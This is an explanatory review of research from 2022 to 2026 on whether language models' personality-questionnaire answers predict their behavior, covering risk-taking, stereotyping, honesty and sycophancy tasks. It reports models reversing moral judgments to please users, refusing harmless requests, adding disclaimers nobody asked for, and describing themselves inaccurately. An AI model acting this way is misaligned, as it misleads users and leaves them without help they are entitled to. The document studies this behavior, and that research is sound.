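# The personality illusion: why language models' self-reported traits fail to predict their behavior

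## Personality questionnaires for language models, 2022 to mid-2025

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving them personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The models complete these without trouble, and their scores look human and often change little when the test is repeated. It is much less clear whether the scores predict anything a model does. If they did, they could offer an easy way to find out in advance whether a model will flatter its users or take risks with their money. In *The Personality Illusion* (September 2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' answers directly with their behavior and found little connection. Until then, most of the evidence for and against the scores' ability to predict behavior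 had come from the questionnaires themselves.

### What the questionnaires ask

Personality psychologists usually describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and order), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood, the opposite of emotional stability). The list came largely from the language people use to describe personality. People rated themselves and others on long lists of adjectives, and statistical analysis found that the adjectives fell into about five clusters, with "talkative" grouped with "energetic", for example, and "irresponsible" with "lazy".

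The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures these traits with 44 short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait score is the average rating across that trait's statements. Agreeing that one is talkative raises the extraversion score, while agreeing that one is quiet lowers it, so the scorer subtracts ratings of statements like the second from 6 before averaging. The Self-Regulation Questionnaire (SRQ) also asks respondents to rate statements about themselves, but it measures something narrower, the ability to control impulses and keep pursuing a goal. Han and colleagues converted its raw scores to a 1–5 scale to match the BFI. When a model rates statements about itself, its ratings are called self-reports.

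A model can take a personality test thousands of times, while a person usually takes it once, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as one sitting. The two settings that matter most are the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Han and colleagues used three system prompts (an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions"), three temperatures and three runs of each combination, for 27 answers to each statement. Each query contained the statement, the scale and a request for a single number.

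Self-reports also depend on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well follow a questionnaire item with another item instead of an answer. Han and colleagues therefore ended the base models' prompt with "My rating is", which a number would naturally follow. Instruction-tuned models, which include the chatbots people use, are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Their self-reports are far more orderly than those of base models.

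### Getting the same answer is not getting the right one

In an invented example, two models rate the statement "I stick to my view when others disagree" twenty times each. The first gives it a 5 every time, and the second gives it a 2 every time. A user then disputes a hundred correct answers from each model. The first backs down 80 times and the second 30 times. The questionnaire has excellent reliability, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. Its predictive validity, meaning how well the score predicts behavior measured separately, is negative in this example, since anyone who used the scores to choose the model that backs down less would choose the wrong one.

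Psychologists do not expect high predictive validity in people either. They express it as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In humans, the correlation between one broad trait and one specific behavior is typically around .20 and rarely exceeds about .30. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that the trait accounts for, which is 4 percent at .20 and 9 percent at .30. Someone's agreeableness is a weak predictor of whether they will give way in one particular argument, but a better predictor of how they behave over a year of arguments. So a model's score could predict behavior as well as a person's does and still be a weak predictor in any single task.

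A relation that weak is also hard to detect. If the true correlation is .20, a study needs roughly 190 independent respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Studies of language models typically include only one or two dozen models. They enlarge their samples by running each model repeatedly, but repeated runs of the same model are not independent respondents.

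### The case that the scores mean something

In one of the first attempts, in 2022, Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a six-trait personality inventory and a survey of values, and its answers formed an inconsistent pattern. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from Google DeepMind and Cambridge, was the most thorough defense of the method. A later version covers 18 models.

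Serapio-García and colleagues first needed a set of varied respondents, because test theory relies on differences between people and one model is only one respondent. They created simulated respondents by putting a short biography (such as "I like to remodel homes") before each statement and telling the model to answer in a way that matched the biography. Combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The researchers used the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one out. They presented each statement alone so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

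They then checked internal consistency, a form of reliability that asks whether the statements meant to measure one trait rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k statements,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total score).

If ratings of the statements rise and fall together, their total varies much more than the individual ratings do, and alpha approaches 1. For Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned Google model, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high .90s. For PaLM 62B, the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67 depending on the trait. A negative alpha means that ratings that should agree tend to move in opposite directions. A model can produce this result by giving similar ratings to "talkative" and "quiet", regardless of what the statements mean.

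To test validity, the researchers then correlated scores on the main questionnaire, a 300-statement inventory of the Big Five, with scores on the BFI. The average correlation was .90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and for GPT-4o, and about zero for the base versions of Llama 2, Meta's model family. They also gave the models 11 questionnaires on aggression, mood, values, creativity and other characteristics that correlate with the Big Five in humans. In the larger instruction-tuned models, these correlations mostly followed the human pattern. For example, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression, and conscientiousness in Flan-PaLM 540B correlated at .74 with valuing achievement.

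This structure is real, but it only links one questionnaire to another. The Big Five were derived from how words go together, so a system that has learned those patterns should be able to reproduce them. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about agreeable people will have learned that they don't report hitting anyone.

Serapio-García and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a test outside the questionnaires. They wrote 2,250 prompts, each asking for a given trait at one of nine levels from extremely low to extremely high, and had four large models write social media posts under each prompt. Separate software estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 for the same kind of comparison in people.

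That is well above the human benchmark, but the same prompts shaped both scores. A model told to be extremely extraverted will answer the questionnaire as an extravert and write an extraverted post, and the two will correlate because both follow the same instruction. The result shows that large models can keep to a description across two kinds of writing, which is useful for building characters, but not that a model's score without such an instruction predicts anything. A status update written in character is also closer to another self-description than to a decision with something at stake.

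Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, measured the models' default profiles, without assigning them characters. They used the BFI and a 28-statement questionnaire on four darker traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The Big Five profiles of the six English-language models were "surprisingly homogeneous". This may mean that the test picks up something the models share, but scores that hardly differ between models cannot predict differences in their behavior.

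The favorable view persisted through 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the Serapio-García work that year as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In December, three months after the Han study, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presented it as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots.

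### The doubts

Gupta and colleagues objected in 2023 that the scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. If two phrasings that mean the same to a reader produce different personalities, it is hard to say which one belongs to the model. Scores may also change when the test is repeated over time. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reported "limited temporal stability" in its subtitle, but the results varied by model. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a release about the research, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent, while GPT-4 and Gemini gave variable results.

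A more basic objection is to averaging a model's answers into trait scores. This is justified in people because their answers to the BFI's 44 statements fall into five groups, one for each trait. Sühr and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint published in 2025, questioned whether this structure holds in models. Where it does not, a model still gets an agreeableness score, but the score is an average of answers that have no common cause. The Serapio-García results only partly answer this objection for large instruction-tuned models, because the variation they analyzed came from the biographies.

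Models' answers may also reflect social desirability, the tendency, known from human surveys, to give answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha and colleagues examined this in 2024. The pattern is easy to see in later BFI scores from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which averaged 20 runs per model and compared the averages with published human figures. Standard deviations are in brackets.

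| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.69 (0.17) | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.15 (0.28) | 3.10 (0.37) | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.98 (0.39) | 2.11 (0.21) | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores about one and a half human standard deviations above the average person on conscientiousness and about one below on neuroticism. On extraversion, where the good answer is least obvious, both models score close to the human average. Changing the temperature barely moved the averages. The models' standard deviations, shown in brackets, measure variation in one model's repeated answers, while the human ones measure variation between people, so the small numbers do not mean that models are more alike than people are.

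None of this proves the scores wrong. A model trained to be helpful and even-tempered might give flattering answers because they are accurate. Checking this requires comparing the model's answers with its behavior. Ai and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024, between the traits that models claimed and the choices they made. By mid-2025, the field still lacked a broader test that covered many models, used several established tasks from psychology, and drew on human research to predict how each trait should affect behavior.

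### The practice in 2026

Researchers continue to give models personality questionnaires, over the objections of others. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues checked models' test answers against six defining characteristics of personality in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026). In *Personality Without Persons* (2026), Zierahn and three co-authors argued that human frameworks produce misleading descriptions of models.

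A study in *Royal Society Open Science* that year found that chatbots' personality scores also changed with the language of the questionnaire. According to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), researchers in China gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a 60-statement successor to the BFI in English and in Chinese, thirty times each. The French chatbot Le Chat also took it in French. Bilingual people's scores shift somewhat between languages too, so the result doesn't rule out that a model has a personality, but a profile measured in English may not describe the same chatbot in Chinese.

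In November 2026 a team of psychologists reported on seven models and 70 people in *Scientific Reports*. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), they questioned each model ten times in German, using rating scales and open questions about interests, hopes and typical behavior under stress. The models' profiles were fairly stable, and more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people's. Human raters who read the open answers also tended to score the models higher, especially on emotional stability. This agreement gives the self-reports only limited support, because the raters read the models' descriptions of how they behave under stress and did not observe the behavior itself.

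## September 2025: questionnaire answers compared with behavior

Han and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Cambridge ran the broader test that the field lacked. They gave language models the BFI and the SRQ, put them through tasks adapted from psychology experiments, and checked whether the scores correlated with the behavior. An early version, *Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The full preprint followed in September, and the team presented it that year at a workshop at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference.

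ICML then accepted the work for 2026. The ICML abstract is identical to the workshop abstract and contains no numerical results. In their ICML summary, Han and colleagues report a total of 18 models, which is consistent with the preprint's six base and twelve instruction-tuned models. The detailed numbers come from the preprint.

### Training makes the self-reports steadier

The first experiment examined when an orderly profile appears during a model's training. The researchers gave both questionnaires to six open-source base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base versions did.

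Their scores also varied less between runs, and the drop was significant for five of the six traits (the Big Five plus self-regulation). Han and colleagues put the drop at 40 to 45 percent in their introduction and at 60 to 66 percent in a figure caption. The first range may refer to standard deviations and the second to variances, since cutting a standard deviation by 40 percent cuts the variance by 64 percent.

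People with good self-regulation tend to be more open, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, while the evidence on extraversion is mixed. The tuned models' scores also followed this pattern more strongly and more consistently than the base models' scores.

This agrees with what Serapio-García and colleagues had found for PaLM and its tuned version. But tuning may not have changed the models' characters. A base model that completes "My rating is" with a more or less random number will average about 3 on every trait, with a wide spread. Once training teaches the model to answer the question, its scores will vary less and move away from the middle, most likely toward the socially desirable end of the scale.

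### The tasks

In the second experiment, Han and colleagues tested twelve instruction-tuned models. Four were from Meta's Llama family, four were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others included GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did four behavioral tasks, which yielded five measures.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking by how many cards the model would turn over, with more cards counting as more risk. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number of winning and losing cards. Each winning card adds points, while a losing card subtracts points and ends the game. The model must try to maximize its points, and it replies with a single number of cards from 0 to 32.

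That number depends on arithmetic as well as risk tolerance. Suppose 31 cards win 30 points each and one card loses 250. After k winning cards, 31 − k winners and the one loser remain, so the next card is worth turning if 30 × (31 − k) is more than 250. This holds for the first 23 cards, so 23 is the best answer. A model that answers 10 may be cautious, or it may be bad at working this out without writing anything down.

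The stereotyping task adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The models' version isn't timed. One prompt lists ten words, including "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile", and tells the model to write "Black" or "White" after each. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and a high score means stereotypical pairings. The bias it measures is less implicit than the test's name suggests, because a model that recognizes the test could alternate the two groups, while people have trouble controlling their reaction times.

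For honesty, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 (a random guess) to 10 (certain). A further prompt repeats the question along with the model's answer and asks for the confidence rating again. Han and colleagues derived two measures from this:

- *Epistemic honesty* compares confidence with accuracy. A model that is 90 percent confident on average and right 70 percent of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.
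- *Self-reflective honesty* compares the two confidence ratings with each other. A model that is certain of a wrong answer both times does well on this measure.

In the sycophancy task, the model reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma again, with a user who prefers the opposite answer "because I think this is the more ethical choice". The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model's answer changes.

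A model may change its answer because it gave way to the user or because it had no settled view. A model that answers a hard dilemma almost at random will often reverse itself without any pressure. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, the blogger haliseker ran a version of this task with 52 dilemmas and found that reversals were concentrated where the model's initial answers had varied. On the dilemmas with few reversals, the model had given the same initial answer 99.5 percent of the time. So the sycophancy score probably reflects a good deal of indecision.

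### Counting the signs

To connect self-reports with behavior, Han and colleagues fitted regressions for each trait and task. In the simplest form,

behavior = a + b × trait score,

where b is the change in behavior that goes with one more point on the trait. They used mixed-effects models, which give each group of related observations its own baseline, so that repeated runs of one model do not count as unrelated.

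They then compared the sign of b with the direction expected from published research on people. Human studies link agreeableness with more sycophancy, for example, so for that pair any positive b counts as a match and any negative b as a mismatch. Six traits and five measures make 30 pairs. The human evidence is unclear for two of them, neuroticism with risk-taking and conscientiousness with sycophancy.

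Some of the other expectations are also rather loosely grounded. For sycophancy, the researchers relied partly on studies of how job applicants ingratiate themselves in interviews, which is quite different from changing one's answer to a moral dilemma.

About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction expected from humans. That share was 75 percent for agreeableness but only 30 percent for neuroticism.

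The table below gives the results for all twelve models together. Each cell shows the sign expected from humans, followed by the coefficient b. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level, and a question mark means the expected sign is unclear. Coefficients can't be compared across columns because the columns have different units. The self-regulation coefficients are probably small because the regressions used that questionnaire's raw scores, which cover a much wider range than 1 to 5.

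| Trait | Risk-taking | Stereotyping | Overconfidence | Inconsistent confidence | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | + / −0.43 | − / −0.08* | − / 1.80 | − / −1.56 | − / −4.70* |
| Conscientiousness | − / 0.76 | − / −0.05 | − / 3.75* | − / 1.17 | ? / −6.42* |
| Extraversion | + / −0.66 | + / 0.03 | + / 1.06 | − / −0.15 | + / 1.13 |
| Agreeableness | − / −0.96 | − / 0.03 | − / −0.75 | − / −3.48* | + / 0.91 |
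| Neuroticism | ? / −0.79 | + / 0.06 | + / 2.12 | + / −3.06* | + / −5.41* |
| Self-regulation | − / 0.01 | − / 0.00* | − / −0.15* | − / −0.04 | + / −0.04 |

Excluding the two unclear pairs and the one coefficient that rounds to zero, 16 of 27 signs match, close to the half expected by chance. No trait significantly predicted risk-taking.

Higher self-reported openness went with less stereotyping, steadier confidence and less sycophancy in all five groupings that Han and colleagues analyzed: all models, small models, large models, the Llama family and the Qwen family. However, few of these coefficients were statistically significant, and the groupings overlap, so the five results don't independently confirm the pattern.

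Han and colleagues also scored each model by the percentage of its coefficients that had the sign expected for humans. Most scores were near 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3 235B 82 percent, but only Qwen3 235B's score was clearly above chance.

A rough calculation supports that reading. If all 28 pairs with a clear expectation counted, 68 percent would mean 19 matching signs. Among twelve models with random signs, at least one would get 19 or more about 40 percent of the time. Qwen's 82 percent would mean 23 matches, which a given model would reach by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. This calculation treats the signs as independent, but the traits tend to be correlated. To allow for that, Han and colleagues also computed intervals by resampling whole traits or whole tasks, and reported the more cautious result.

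The Qwen result did not hold up well in a follow-up study by several of the same researchers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the model again, using questionnaires written for each task. The model's answers correlated with its behavior at .72 when both were collected in the same session, but at −.14 when they were collected in separate sessions, as in the 2025 study. This was not an exact replication because the questionnaires were different, but it gives little reason to think that Qwen3 235B's self-reports are unusually accurate.

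### Agreeableness and sycophancy

The sign count can leave out a lot, as the link between agreeableness and sycophancy shows. The coefficient was −10.46 among the small models and +6.61 among the large ones, and both were significant. For all twelve models together, it was +0.91, which was not significant.

If these coefficients are in the task's own units, each extra point of self-reported agreeableness went with about ten percentage points fewer reversals in small models and six to seven percentage points more in large ones. The relation almost disappeared when the two groups were pooled. The pooled coefficient still has the sign expected from humans, so it counts as a match when only signs are compared, as does the much stronger result for large models.

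The small models count as a mismatch, but their self-reports did carry information about their behavior. If agreeable answers reliably went with less sycophancy, a developer could reverse the scale and still use it to predict sycophancy. The sign count therefore mixes up whether self-reports predict behavior with whether they predict it the way they do in people.

This makes the 24 percent more interesting than the 52 percent. If scores and behavior were unrelated, about 5 percent of the associations would be significant at the usual threshold, or 10 percent at the looser one that Han and colleagues also marked in their tables. They found 24 percent, more than twice the higher figure. Some of the excess may come from the prompts rather than from traits. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" could both raise a model's agreeableness rating and make it more likely to go along with the user,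 so the two would be correlated across runs.

A developer would still struggle to use these associations, because reversing the scale would improve predictions for the small models and worsen them for the large ones. Within the Llama and Qwen families, which include models of several sizes, the coefficients were −2.90 and −1.80, neither of them significant. A prediction test would settle the matter by estimating the relation in some models and checking whether it predicts the behavior of others. Counting the signs of the associations cannot replace that test. The study makes a strong case that models do not share the human pattern of links between traits and behavior, but a weaker one that their self-reports predict nothing.

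### How much was there to detect?

Questionnaire answers and behavior can correlate only if both vary. Human studies compare people who differ in agreeableness. In the Han study, repeated runs of the same model differed only in their settings, and none of the system prompts described a character. Kocielnik and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier design, arguing that such settings add randomness but do not specify who the model is, so nothing lasting connects the questionnaire to a task in a separate session.

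Instruction tuning makes the problem worse, because the first experiment showed that it shrinks the variation in scores, and the second experiment used only instruction-tuned models. In the later steering study, for example, GPT-5's agreeableness ratings varied only a quarter as much across runs as people's ratings vary from person to person. If the typical human correlation of .20 also held for a model, narrowing the range of scores that much would reduce it to about .05, which takes around 3,000 independent observations to detect.

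Comparing different models avoids this difficulty, but there are few models to compare. With twelve, a correlation must reach about .58 to be statistically significant, nearly three times the usual size in people.

So the study could easily have missed a weak relation between answers and behavior like the one found in humans. This matters most for whether models have traits at all. It is a weaker defense of the questionnaires, because anyone who tests a chatbot at its default settings gets the same narrow range of scores.

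Han and colleagues explain the mismatch by arguing that current training methods make a model's language more plausible without making its behavior more regular, and that models lack the goals, motivations and lasting internal states that tie human traits to human actions. This may be right, but neither experiment tests it. Both would have produced much the same results if models had stable tendencies that the BFI does not measure.

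### Familiar tests and missing models

The BFI and the tasks are well known, so the models' training data probably included them. Han and colleagues gave three reasons why this does not undermine the results. First, they were testing whether a model organizes its knowledge coherently, and having seen a test does not by itself produce a coherent link between self-description and behavior. Second, developers often train models to do well on mathematics benchmarks but rarely on these tasks. Finally, the gap between self-description and behavior persisted in the third experiment, when the researchers told the models to take on a personality.

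The point about training targets is the most convincing of the three, but familiarity with the BFI could still have helped create the gap. A model that has read a lot about the BFI may have learned how a well-adjusted person answers it, but not how many cards such a person turns over. Its self-reports would then be more polished than its behavior, which is roughly what the study found.

The researchers acknowledged that they relied mainly on the Big Five and used only four tasks. They suggested adding other personality inventories and questionnaires about values. They also called for tests of other architectures, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, although Qwen3 235B is one of these.

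The most important limit of "The Personality Illusion" is that it tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that reasons about each questionnaire statement might describe itself more accurately or act more in line with its description.

haliseker tried this on a small scale with two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Each took the BFI under 27 combinations of settings, sometimes writing hundreds of words about a single rating, and then did the sycophancy task. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was −.02 in both, and no other trait predicted sycophancy either. The Llama-based model rated itself as more agreeable than the Qwen-based one (3.55 against 3.31) but reversed its answers much less often, 11.9 percent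 of the time against 31.2 percent.

Two models are too few to show a pattern across models. If the correlations within each model rest on the 27 combinations of settings, only those above about .38 would have been significant, so a link as strong as those usually found in humans would have been missed here too. The written reasoning is more informative. In 73 percent of the reversals, the model built a new ethical argument for the user's side, such as by switching from saving the most lives to respecting each person's right to life. It openly deferred to the user in only 15 percent.

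## 2026: was the questionnaire at fault?

Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict single acts, so the mismatch in the 2025 study could have come from the questionnaire rather than the models. A Big Five inventory leaves out the situation by design. It measures how cautious someone is in general, and a card game with known odds is only one of many occasions for caution. Psychologists also derived the five traits from descriptions of people, and chatbots may differ from one another in other ways. If either problem explains the gap, a better questionnaire should close it, and researchers tried to write one in three 2026 studies.

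### Scenarios matched to each statement

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tied each questionnaire statement to situations that call for the behavior it describes. They collected 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could apply to a chatbot giving advice, which ruled out statements such as one about sweating when anxious. They then reworded each remaining statement as a claim about the advice the model gives. For example, a statement about trying to see things from the perspective of someone who has upset you became a claim that the model recommends doing so.

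For each claim, a language model wrote 16 scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the claim and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. The 25 tested models answered in their own words, and a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, recorded which action each answer recommended. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.

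Self-reports still predicted the recommendations poorly. For example, models frequently endorsed thinking before acting but then often recommended the impulsive action. That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkers kept only scenarios that posed a real dilemma. Someone can believe in thinking before acting and still tell a friend to take a good offer that expires tonight. Stronger evidence would be that the models claiming the most caution recommended quick action as often as the rest.

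Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one model can differ very little, and this lack of variation was a weakness of the 2025 study. They gave each model every scenario 20 times. Even where human annotators split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91 percent of runs on average. Comparing different models avoids this problem, because each model contributes one average score and one average behavior.

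Even 25 models are a small sample, though, so only correlations above about .40 would be significant. Models also differ from each other less than people do. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83 percent of the answers agreed on average, no matter how much the annotators disagreed.

This consistency is relevant to Han and colleagues' suggestion that models lack the lasting internal states behind human traits. A model that gives the same advice 18 times out of 20 has a tendency, at least in that scenario, even if its self-report doesn't reflect it.

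### Traits taken from chatbots

Taubenfeld and colleagues had still started from human questionnaires. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for and agreeing too readily with the user. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind the Big Five, then grouped 100 of the items into five traits. The traits did not reproduce the Big Five. Their reliability was excellent, with Cronbach's alpha at .93 or higher.

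To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts that invited the relevant behavior without requiring it, and collected five responses per prompt from each model. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses. Three language models rated the full set, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
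| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | adapts, structures, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles, offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at only .09 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Human ratings correlated with AI judges' ratings at .51, so the models did behave differently in ways that observers could see. Guardedness is the clearest case. Its human ratings were the most reliable of any trait, but the models' self-reports did not predict them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard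 deviations above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 that rises to .71 after correction for measurement error. The uncorrected figure has a very wide interval, from −.18 to .70, but analyzing each prompt separately gave firmer support, with an average correlation of .22 that was unlikely to be chance. Self-reported verbosity may therefore partly reflect how much unrequested material a model adds, though it did not predict how many words the model wrote (.12).

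Besides having the models rate statements, Contreras had them choose among four options in short scenarios about the same kinds of behavior. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. A developer looking for the most cautious model could therefore get different answers from the two kinds of self-report.

These results make it unlikely that human vocabulary caused the gap. They are weaker evidence about whether the traits' breadth caused it, because the new traits are broad too. Responsiveness, for instance, draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behavior that Contreras started with.

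The responsiveness row also carries a warning about using AI judges to check self-reports. Suppose a single quality lies behind all three measures, and that self-reports, human ratings and judge ratings correlate with it at s, h and j, none of them negative. Any two measures then correlate at the product of their values, so

(self-report and judges) × (human ratings and judges) = sj × hj = sh × j².

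Since j² cannot exceed 1, this product cannot be larger than sh, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings. But the observed product is about .3, and the correlation is only .18. Self-reports and AI judges' ratings may therefore both reflect something that human ratings do not, perhaps a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. With 25 models, it could still be due to chance, as Contreras acknowledged. But a developer who checked the responsiveness scale only against AI judges would have found a correlation of .53 and concluded that the scale worked. Adding more AI judges would not expose the problem if they all had the same bias.

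### Asking about the behavior itself

The group behind the 2025 study took on the question of breadth directly, in work that Kocielnik and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2026. They replaced the broad traits with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people act on intentions, and an intention to do something depends on three things:

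- *attitude*, or how favorably the person views doing it;
- *subjective norm*, or how far the person feels that others expect it;
- *perceived behavioral control*, or how far the person feels able to do it.

Questionnaires based on the theory specify the action, its target, the context and the time. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The corresponding broad trait item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about .47, more than twice the usual figure for broad traits.

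The study covered 11 instruction-tuned models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1. The models did versions of the four tasks from 2025 (risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy). For each task, the researchers wrote two questionnaires about contrasting policies. For sycophancy, one was about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. They ran each questionnaire under 27 combinations of settings, for 54 runs per model and task. Neither the questionnaire nor the task mentioned the other, and the researchers did not tell the model to be consistent.

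When models completed the questionnaire and the tasks in the same session, with their ratings still in the conversation, the new self-reports predicted behavior fairly well. The average correlation within a model was .40 without the stereotyping task and .25 with it. The Big Five did no better than chance under the same conditions. Only three of the 88 correlations between a trait and a behavior were significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance, and two of the three were in the wrong direction.

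Models varied widely around the average of .40. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached .75 across all the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −.53, so its behavior tended to contradict its stated intentions. Anyone using these questionnaires would first have to check whether their model's answers predict its behavior.

Another, simpler reason answers and actions might agree in the same session is that a series of questions about deferring when uncertain introduces the idea of deferring. Half of each model's runs followed a questionnaire about one policy and half followed one about the other, so if the questions changed the behavior, that would show up as a correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues found signs of this effect when they asked models to evaluate a policy and the models tended to adopt it.

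The stereotyping task gave the opposite result, a correlation of −.59. Models with higher self-reported intention scores for sorting words without bias tended to produce more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to compensatory effort in people, who may show more of a bias when they try hard to suppress it. They included the task as a control because the Theory of Planned Behavior covers deliberate acts, while the Implicit Association Test is supposed to measure automatic ones.

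The comparison with people is shaky. In human studies, stated attitudes and implicit bias usually have a weak positive correlation, around .15 to .25, and occasionally a negative one. The models' version of the test also has no time limit, so it is unclear what automatic response they would have to suppress. The researchers had reason to expect either no correlation or a negative one, so only a positive correlation would have counted against their account. The negative correlation was close to perfect in the two Claude models (−.97 and −.95) and small or absent in three others, including GPT-4o mini. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes models' stated attitudes about bias more than their associations. That would fit the pattern, but the study did not compare models before and after such training.

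### A new conversation for the task

Next the researchers gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, with the same settings but no record of the earlier answers. This is closer to how people usually use a model, since their conversations don't include its developer's tests. The table gives the correlations between self-report and behavior in both arrangements. The last two columns show stability, which is how well self-reports and behavior each matched across the two arrangements. The self-report is attitude in the honesty row and intention in the others.

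| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Coherence mostly survived for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The likely reason is in the stability columns. Models described their sycophancy in much the same way whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, but removing the questionnaire changed their behavior so much that how they behaved in one arrangement did not predict how they behaved in the other. Stereotyping hardly changed, so its odd negative relation with self-reports remained.

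Kocielnik and colleagues use this contrast to separate two explanations for coherence. One is a common cause, in which training shapes both what a model says about itself and what it does, so the two match even in different conversations. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire influences the behavior because it is still in the conversation. They attribute the coherence in honesty and stereotyping to a common cause and the sycophancy result to priming.

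The evidence that priming explains the sycophancy correlation is strong, because the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire was removed. A common cause in training is harder to establish, because the separate sessions still shared a system prompt and a temperature, and either could have affected both the answers and the behavior. For honesty, the two policies, keeping confidence calibrated and keeping it stable, were also not true opposites, so the researchers could not run one of their checks. They call the honesty result provisional.

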